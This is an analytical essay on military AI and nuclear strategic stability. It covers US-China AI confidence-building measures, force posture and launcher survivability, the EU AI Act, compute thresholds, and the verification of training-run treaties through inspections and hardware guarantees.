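Governments applied a purpose test again in 1995, when they banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the ban sets no limit on a laser's power or other technical features, and they judge it a success so far. But engineers build a laser weapon for a particular job, while a general-purpose model may be good at choosing targets even though nobody designed it to.

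### Promises about military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the broadest attempt to write such rules for AI. The US State Department launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 governments, not including China or Russia, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, but governments that endorse it say they will review military AI for compliance with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, train operators, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

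They also promise that their military AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that they will test it for those uses. This is sensible for a system that recognises mines on the seabed, but harder to do with a general-purpose model. An army can list the uses it has approved and test the model for each one, but the model will still be able to do things that are not on the list.

The February version included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, which the State Department dropped in November. A year later, in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define human control or say how it would be verified. Their agreement also covers only the decision itself, so both countries can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets.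 According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the statement an important point of agreement, but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House used the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government used "AI" and promised it "in November 2026". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China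 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### What a warning channel can do

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the dialogue and the channel in the September agreement as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The agreement is not arms control, as Lonergan argues. The dialogue and the channel do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

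Schelling's model of surprise attack helps explain the difference between arms control and confidence-building measures. Arms control changes the payoffs, for instance by making a first strike less damaging. A confidence-building measure instead affects q, each side's estimate of the probability that the other is about to attack. Suppose both sides have weapons that make attacking rational once q exceeds 20 percent. Software from one country breaks into the other's command network, and the victim puts q at 30 percent. Then an official from the first country calls to explain that an AI system exceeded its instructions.

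The value of the call depends on how likely an attacker would be to make it too. Suppose a government with no hostile plans would call nine times out of ten. If a government preparing to attack would call just as often, to buy time, q stays at 30 percent. If the attacker would call only 45 percent of the time, the call lowers q to about 18 percent, just below the danger point. But on the same assumptions, silence would raise q to about 70 percent.

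An unanswered phone could therefore make a crisis worse. AsiaOne reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the usefulness of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman expects Chinese officials would not talk until their top leaders had agreed on a response, which might take days. Americans who know this would find silence less alarming, but the channel would still be little help in the first hours, when they would need it most. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of November 17, the two governments had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

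It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi called for more communication about AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

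BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Xinhua did not mention one. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. They may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, although it lasted only an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

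### Which military uses governments could control

Lamberth and Scharre think that banning all military AI would be as impractical as a promise by nineteenth-century governments not to industrialize. But they think governments might control particular uses under the right conditions, which they identify from the history of earlier weapons.

Governments have to want the rule, and they give up weapons more readily when those weapons are not especially useful and seem cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but governments have banned chemical weapons much more successfully because they value nuclear weapons more. Governments also keep to an agreement more from fear of retaliation in kind than because it is legally binding.

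The rule also has to be workable. All parties must understand where the line is, and outright bans have generally lasted better in wartime than rules with exceptions. Armed forces must be able to avoid breaking the rule by accident. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and bombed central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both countries abandoned the restraint they had shown towards each other's cities. Governments need some way to tell whether others are complying, and the fewer countries they need to persuade, the better.

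Rules for uncrewed ships meet these conditions fairly well. A captain can see whether an armed drone boat keeps its distance, whatever software it runs. Lamberth and Scharre suggest an agreement on such vessels, drawing on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also consider swarms of small armed drones, which look much the same whether a person or a program controls them. Governments could ban all small armed drones, as earlier treaties banned whole classes of missile regardless of warhead. Such a ban would be easier to verify, but armies would also have to give up remotely piloted drones, and few that have watched the war in Ukraine are likely to agree.

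AI that helps officers choose targets meets hardly any of the conditions. It is useful, many countries can build it, experts disagree about how much help is too much, and outsiders cannot observe it in use.

### A use can change overnight

If a permitted system differs from a forbidden one only in its software, the owner can install the forbidden software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until someone solves this problem. With a general-purpose model, the owner may not need new software. Officers who use a model to plan fuel deliveries can ask it to rank targets instead, then delete the record of the request.

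Russia could not have quickly or secretly removed the concrete that START II required in its silos, so other countries would have had warning if it tried. Someone could break a promise about how a model is used without any such warning. Crowe's reasoning about the German fleet therefore applies fully, and a cautious planner will keep preparing for whatever a rival's models can do.

Technical fixes might eventually help. Lamberth and Scharre discuss devices that would alert inspectors whenever a military system's software changed, and chips with permanently fixed code. Such continuous monitoring needs further technical progress and governments willing to accept it. If an army improved its software just before a war, the alert might also convince its rival that it was cheating. Fixed code suits a simple weapon better than a model whose behaviour changes with each request.

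### How the European Union came to regulate models too

The European Union tried to build its AI law around uses and had to change its approach before it finished. In the European Commission's draft of April 2021, the rules for a system depended on its intended purpose. The Commission proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It also listed high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and assessing asylum claims. Companies selling systems for those uses would have to test and document them and arrange for human oversight. Chatbot providers would have to make sure people were told they were talking to a machine, and there would be no new requirements for most other systems.

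The draft defined a system's intended purpose by what its provider wrote in the instructions and advertising. The maker of a general-purpose model could honestly leave that purpose unspecified. If another company then built a hiring tool on the model, that company would have to fulfill all the duties for a high-risk system, but only the model's maker would know how the model was trained and on what data.

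Lawmakers tried several solutions. In late 2021 a draft from the member states' governments left general-purpose systems outside the law until someone gave them a regulated purpose. A year later, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments wanted to apply high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use in a high-risk way. Systems were exempt if their providers had ruled out all such uses in good faith. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models that autumn, but negotiators agreed on such rules in December.

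The final AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its maker sells it. Makers must document these models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training compute, its maker must also assess and reduce the risks. The Act also keeps the original sorting by use. Wang and colleagues note that a company that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's legal duties.

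The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it is not a model for an arms control treaty. It is still evidence against judging only uses, because European lawmakers decided that rules about uses were not enough even though they could rely on courts, regulators and large fines.

Wang and colleagues would make such exceptions rare, accepting rules based on technical properties only if rules about uses are impractical, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. They consider early intervention especially important when harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, because penalties afterwards may come too late. A model that could help disarm a nuclear power might well qualify for an exception, which would make the argument for judging uses weakest in the cases that matter most for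 strategic stability.

### Singling out nuclear launch

Someone who favours judging uses can concede most of this and still argue that governments should make rules for a few acts with very high stakes. Launching nuclear weapons is the clearest example. Only nine countries have them, so few governments would need to agree. The rule that a human must decide is short, and most leaders do not want to hand the decision to a machine. A public promise also gives a country's own officers and weapons designers a reason to refuse proposals for more automation.

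Lamberth and Scharre doubt that a rival could observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control. That matters less if nobody has much to gain by cheating, which is probably true in normal times. But Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter. Once officials activated it in a crisis, it would check for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, it would pass the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a bunker. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but kept the officers.

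Human control can also become a formality. Suppose one model interprets warnings, another drafts a launch plan from them, and a general has four minutes to approve it. A human still makes the decision, as Biden and Xi agreed one should, but has no time to check the models' work. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" requires, so that they cannot use the same words for very different degrees of automation. AsiaOne, which describes Jiang's proposal, also reports one by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems.

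Sisson's rule addresses a more likely danger than a machine launching missiles by itself, but it would be harder to apply. A victim that finds an intruder in its command network may not know whether a human ordered the attack, an AI system exceeded its instructions, or someone else took control of the system. This uncertainty would be less dangerous if the victim's forces were safe enough to give it time to investigate. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

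## The view that the effect depends on force posture

A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network can spend days investigating if most of its missiles are on submarines that nobody can find. If all its missiles are in known silos, it may feel it has only minutes, even though the intruding software could be identical. People who judge AI by force posture conclude that nobody can call a capability stabilizing or destabilizing without knowing which forces it will face. They also think the surest way to make military AI less dangerous is to make those forces harder to destroy.

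Mobile missile launchers, heavy trucks that carry a missile and survive by moving and hiding, show why posture matters. Russia and China have them, but the United States, Britain and France do not, as Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Software that picks out these trucks in satellite images is therefore a much bigger worry for China than for Britain. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to that report, AI had increased Chinese and Russian fears of American tracking, and it could upset the balance by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible.

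### A hundred launchers

The following example uses invented numbers. A country has 100 mobile launchers, each with one missile. Its rival uses AI to search for them and destroys 90 percent of those it finds. If the rival finds half, it destroys 45 and 55 survive. If better image analysis lets it find 95 percent, it destroys about 85 and only about 15 survive.

A second country has the same 100 launchers and 60 more missiles safe at sea.

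| Share of launchers found | Missiles left, launchers only | Missiles left, with 60 at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 55 | 115 |
| 95 percent | about 15 | about 75 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 70 |

Whether the software improvement is alarming or tolerable depends on a country's force posture. Each country loses about 40 missiles because of it. The first country might still deter an attack with its remaining 15, since they could destroy 15 cities. But if the rival has a missile defence that can stop 20, the first country may be unable to retaliate, while the second can still get about 55 missiles through.

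Like the earlier example of an exchange between silos, this arithmetic leaves a lot out. The figures are averages, and a single trick that fools the software could hide dozens of launchers at once. Destroying a launcher also takes more than finding it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that an attacker would have to track launchers across a large country simultaneously, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. The other side would be trying to hide them throughout.

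The United States has more to lose if submarines become easier to find. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Saalman summarizes, warned that AI and better sensors might threaten the American submarine fleet, and suggested that the United States explore road-mobile missiles of its own as a hedge. Horowitz doubts that the oceans will become transparent soon, because underwater drones have little room for batteries and radio signals travel badly through seawater. But he concedes that the risk would grow if technology advanced faster than most experts assume, as some AI has. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, AI researchers expected on average to wait about 45 years for an algorithm that could do mathematical research, but AI was making discoveries in mathematics within nine years. The batteries that underwater drones depend on have improved much more slowly.

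Image analysis that finds launchers can also help verify a treaty that limits them. The Tsinghua report suggested using AI in this way to supervise nuclear facilities. An inspector needs a reliable total, which can be weeks old, whereas an attacker needs each launcher's current location. Under the START I treaty of 1991, either side could ask the other to park some of its mobile launchers in the open for satellites to photograph, after which the launchers could hide again. AI would make such counts cheaper and more accurate, but the same program could still be used to hunt launchers in a war.

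### When the computer reports an attack

Governments also use software to tell whether they are under attack. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warnings and send orders to their nuclear forces. The American version may include more than 200 separate systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025).

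Early warning has relied on automation from the beginning. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, writes that the SAGE air defence network, begun in the early 1950s, used large computers to process radar data, and that American satellites of the 1970s automatically detected the heat of missile plumes. Engineers now hope that AI can combine data from many sensors and tell missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command. Hays writes that the United States has not explicitly decided to use AI at the points where people make the critical choices. These accounts can both be true, because a military can use AI in nuclear command to sort radar data without using it to recommend a launch.

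There are no records of large nuclear attacks to train such tools on, so, as Horowitz notes, the training data would have to be simulated. The software might then fail on something the simulation left out. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction.

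Even an excellent warning program would produce mostly false alarms in peacetime, because real attacks are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being genuine. In a crisis that raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, an alarm has about a 91 percent chance of being genuine. Officers would then have good reason to believe it, but about one alarm in eleven would still be false.

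A country that can absorb an attack and still retaliate can wait to see whether anything explodes before responding to a warning, while one that plans to launch on warning must decide before then. Better software reduces the number of false alarms, but the harm each remaining one might cause depends on the country's force posture.

Horowitz suggests that faster software could help by giving leaders more time to think. Hays worries that leaders will instead be tempted to act before other sensors have confirmed a warning, and cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Hays would therefore put resilience ahead of speed. If an algorithm detects a launch two minutes sooner, a government with secure forces can use those minutes to check the warning, but one that fears losing its missiles may launch two minutes earlier.

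### Overconfidence, distrust and experience

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, asks when governments would use AI in such dangerous ways. He begins by distinguishing how well a technology works from how well people think it works.

People often expect too much of a new technology, so officers in an armed force that adopts one early may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over better evidence. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people doing a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid didn't flag, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. An officer in Petrov's position who trusted the software that much might have passed the warning on.

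Accidents and disappointments can then push trust too low, even as the technology improves. Horowitz calls this the trust gap. At the start of the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature technologies, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew, which probably made their army less effective. Nuclear warning officers with too little trust in a program might ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

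With more experience, expectations of a system come to match its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. The most dangerous time is before that, when governments are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. Horowitz allows that a little excess distrust may be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

On this view, a government that is confident in its second-strike capability has little to gain from taking a risk with unproven AI, while one that fears a disarming strike may accept the risk in exchange for speed or endurance. Horowitz contrasts the United States with Russia. In 2016, the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, whereas Russia has been developing an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation even more tempting. Horowitz adds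 that a promise to keep nuclear launches under human control would do the most good in the states least sure of their forces, but those states may also be the least willing to make it.

Horowitz offers this as theory. Armed forces have only begun to use modern AI in nuclear operations, and Horowitz writes that "it is hard to make a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one". The American and Russian examples fit the theory, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it. The Soviet Union built its partly automated Perimeter system even though it had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines and mobile launchers, because its leaders doubted they would live to order a launch. This fits the theory if confidence includes confidence in the chain of command, but then the number of surviving missiles is not enough to predict what a government will do.

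Domestic politics could also matter more than posture. Horowitz suggests that an autocrat who distrusts the army might use AI to reduce the number of people who could disobey a launch order. The autocrat would still have that motive even with secure submarines.

General-purpose models raise a further difficulty, because Horowitz's account deals with algorithms built for specific tasks. Officers can learn the weaknesses of a missile-warning program that stays in service for ten years. But if the supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, what they learned about the old model may not apply to the new one, and they might be overconfident in it.

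### Could AI disarm a well-prepared state?

Force posture would stop mattering if AI could reliably find and destroy any nuclear force. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is very unlikely to gain this ability. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fearon uses the term more loosely, for everything from current models to systems far beyond human ability.

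An attacker that wants to escape retaliation has to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and communication links have to work together on the first attempt. Nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target, so the attacker has no good data for estimating its chance of success. A highly capable AI model could run better simulations, but its owner could not find out whether they were accurate before risking the country on an attack.

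The defender can make the problem harder still by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or by choosing patrol routes with a coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Decoys may be the simplest remedy. In the launcher example, suppose the country adds 100 dummy trucks that the rival's software cannot tell from real launchers. The rival finds 95 percent of both kinds, which gives it 190 targets. If it has 100 missiles to fire at them, about 50 will go to real launchers and destroy 45. That leaves 55 launchers, as many as when the rival could find only half of them.

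The rival could respond by building 90 more missiles, so the contest depends partly on money. Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI could win it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the attacker's costs stay the same, the attacker has to spend ten times as much instead. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and fleets of radar satellites to look for mobile launchers and the wakes of submarines. A country with weaker AI might be unable to build countermeasures fast enough.

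A tenfold saving is a lot to expect. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale expects those savings too, because the price of a specialized component is largely engineering and testing. Factories and launch sites would still take time to build, though, and rivals would notice thousands of new satellites.

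Fearon's argument is stronger for large and varied arsenals, because cheap hardware doesn't let an attacker rehearse. Pimpale's scenario is more worrying for a state with a few dozen launchers and little money for decoys. Even Fearon's remedies have drawbacks. Fearon lists smuggling small nuclear bombs into the rival's country in advance as one way a desperate state could preserve its deterrent. That might well deter an attack, but few people would call the result stable. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could bring an arms race and new dangers.

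### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, who writes about deterrence in the same volume, thinks leaders' beliefs and expectations about AI matter more for stability than its true state. He is mainly concerned with a government that attacks a rival's AI laboratories or data centres because it expects to lose the race, but the point applies equally to missiles.

Suppose the rival in the example can really find only half the launchers. If the owner's generals believe it can find 95 percent, they will plan as though only 15 missiles would survive an attack, and they may raise the alert level or prepare to fire early. If the rival's generals make the same mistake, they may attack and face retaliation from 55 missiles. If the rival can find 95 percent but the owner doesn't know it, the owner will stay calm, though its forces are in much greater danger.

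Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what its AI can do in war. This is hard because companies seeking investment have an incentive to make large claims, and foreign analysts read them. Saalman finds that Chinese academic work on AI and nuclear weapons draws heavily on Western writing and American systems, so Chinese analysts may treat an American company's sales pitch as evidence when they assess threats.

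Mueller is not especially pessimistic, since leaders tend to avoid wars they know are very risky. But if beliefs matter this much, a good posture will calm only a government that believes its forces would survive.

### Slow forces and fast software

Nuclear forces change slowly. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, calls the current American programme a "once every 70-year period of modernization" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* estimates that the programme will cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. By contrast, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the balance among AI developers shifts within weeks and months.

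Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that the speed of AI matters less than how quickly armed forces can absorb it, and that they absorb it slowly. This is persuasive for anything that needs new equipment or training, but less so for the search for launchers, because an intelligence agency that already has the satellite images could run a better model on them soon after getting the model. It could also search years of old images for patterns in where the launchers are hidden.

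Some parts of a posture can also change quickly, but these are mostly the dangerous ones. A government needs a decade or more to build a submarine fleet, but it needs far less time to put its missiles on higher alert, let junior commanders launch them or adopt a plan to launch on warning. American planners made a similar choice with their vulnerable bombers in the 1950s. The Arms Control Association instead wants nuclear states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. States whose forces can already survive an attack could do this fairly soon, but a state that has just learned its launchers are easy to find is the least likely to agree.

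Analysts also have to do the calculation separately for each pair of rivals. The nine nuclear-armed countries form 72 pairs of a searching country and a target, although most of these pairs have no serious quarrel. A search program that has little effect on the balance between the United States and Russia might bring the United States close to being able to disarm North Korea. The United States could develop the program for use against North Korea, but Chinese planners would have to assume that it also works on China's missile trucks.

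A step that stabilizes one nuclear relationship can destabilize another. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) notes that a country can offset better tracking by building more weapons. If China does so, it may feel safer from the United States, but American planners will then count the Chinese missiles together with the Russian ones. Concern in Washington about China's growing arsenal, whatever China's reasons for expanding it, has already complicated arms control with Russia. Perry World House names that concern as one of the obstacles to extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, which expired in February 2026.

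Governments may also not know how well their own forces would survive. A government with 100 launchers cannot tell how many its rival has found, and the rival has good reason to keep the number secret. Hacking makes this worse because, as Fearon notes, a government may not know whether someone has already penetrated its systems. A government can use its best model to search for its own launchers, but that will show only what a rival with the same model and the same images could find.

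## The view that compute is the thing to judge

Some people would judge AI by compute because a big data centre stays in one place and draws a lot of power. A government may therefore be able to see the building where a rival trained its software, even though it cannot see how many of its own missile launchers the software has found.

### A training run seen from outside

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions or multiplications. For a language model, they estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six, because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

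A leading chip of 2023 performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 30,000 chips a little over three months. The chips and their cooling would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as a town of 30,000 homes. Newer chips do the job with less, but a run of this size is still an industrial project.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test. The timing matters because a finished model is easy to copy. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Governments that want to control a dangerous model through its hardware can do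 so far more easily before training ends.

The hardware is also concentrated. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. Most of the existing chips' total performance is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold. There may be no records of smuggled chips, and armed forces may keep others in secret facilities that they will not open to a rival.

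### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10²⁶ FLOP and required companies to tell the government about larger training runs and share their safety test results. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because the drafters thought the same amount of compute was riskier in those models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other lawmakers kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

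| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What a model above it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
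| New York's and Illinois's laws | 10²⁶ | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | In force from January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | A risk management plan and reports to a ministry | In force since January 2026 |
| China's draft export list | 10²⁶, or a size or ranking test | An export licence | Draft |

The EU's threshold is the lowest of those in force and carries the strongest penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that the three American state laws reserve some duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company could therefore train an equally dangerous model and have fewer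 duties. KPMG also warns that federal policy may override the state laws. As of January, the details of the duties in South Korea still depended on further regulations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

### A treaty that gives warning

These laws govern what companies owe their own or a host government. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a treaty that would set a compute threshold between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that would use more than an agreed amount of compute on the chips the treaty covers. A run above that amount would be illegal unless its owner declared it and allowed monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare these records with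 chip inventories and could ask for access if the evidence suggested cheating. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

Under a warning agreement, both countries could keep training models as large as they liked, and each would give up only the chance to surprise the other. Barnett's plan would cap training instead. Governments would prohibit runs above the threshold, gather large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The leading country would have to stop training above the threshold and trust that its rival had stopped too.

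Daley thinks advance notice might be worthwhile for both sides if an emergency effort to catch up with a rival's unexpected model would be worse for them than giving up secrecy. The bargain would also require that neither side expect a small, temporary lead to become permanent. If the first country to train a certain model could dominate the other for good, advance notice would help only the country that was behind, and the leader would have no reason to agree. Daley assumes that a bargain is possible and does not try to prove it.

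The warning also has to come before the owner of a secret run has trained and copied the model, because after that inspectors can no longer prevent anything. Daley therefore wants chips that produce evidence during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, from extra inspections to a loss of market access.

### What else the inspectors would learn

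In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Inspectors of data centres would raise the same fear. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, they might want to know how many chips a cluster has, how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival could use this information to learn how fast the country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

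Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Suppose a monitor may ask only whether a training run has passed a given total. If the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on the tenth day and 2 × 10²⁵ on the twentieth, it is using 10²⁴ FLOP a day, and the monitor can infer that about 30,000 chips of the 2023 type are in use. An analyst could combine such answers with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements to estimate when the next model will be ready. The rival can also keep the data and study it later with better AI.

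Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying gives inspectors less data, so they are less certain that it is complying. Politicians who dislike the treaty point to the uncertainty and demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Better analytical tools may help inspectors catch cheats, but they also let inspectors infer more from whatever data they collect, so a technical advance can make agreement harder.

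Daley's main remedy is a requirement called filterability, which means it should be technically possible to separate the answer about compliance from everything else. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to test how much information leaks when someone asks repeatedly or combines the answers with other sources. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it a conjecture that this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. Filterability also could not limit what intelligence agencies learn in other ways.

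No test can settle how much doubt a government should accept. Supporters and opponents of a nuclear test ban argued for years over whether a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. The method could work, but opponents assumed it would be easy and supporters assumed it would be hard. Daley expects similar disputes over hidden training runs and wants panels trusted by all sides to test ways of cheating before negotiating positions become fixed. Comparable work for the test ban took scientists about two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

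### Records signed by the chip

Inspectors would need less access if they could trust records from the chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small "guarantee processor" that would sit with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In a simple version, the processor would count operations and sign the total with a secret digital key. An inspector could then confirm that the record came from that chip and was unaltered, without seeing the model or its training data. Some versions could also block work that broke agreed rules.

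Rival blocs would both have to trust the processor, and each would suspect the other of building in a back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the blocs design it together, or that each supply its own processor. Everything would then pass through both processors, which would lock the device if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want a seal that the other could not break.

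Factories would also need monitoring. If inspectors examined one in every thousand devices at random, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices. Chips already in use would lack the mechanism, so governments would still have to find and register them. Aarne and Petrie think that a basic system could grow fairly quickly but that high confidence would take longer. Until then, a treaty would have to rely more on inspectors and ordinary intelligence.

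### Thresholds go out of date

Even perfect records would show only how much compute a developer used, and developers keep learning to do more with the same amount. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, an ability that takes *C* today will take *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years, or three halvings.

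Ho now thinks the compute needed is falling faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The last column below shows how many 2023-type chips could do the training in about three months.

| Fall in compute needed per year | FLOP needed after two years | Chips needed |
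|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 30,000 |
| 2-fold (Ho's low end) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7,500 |
| 2.83-fold (halving every eight months) | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,750 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁴ | 300 |
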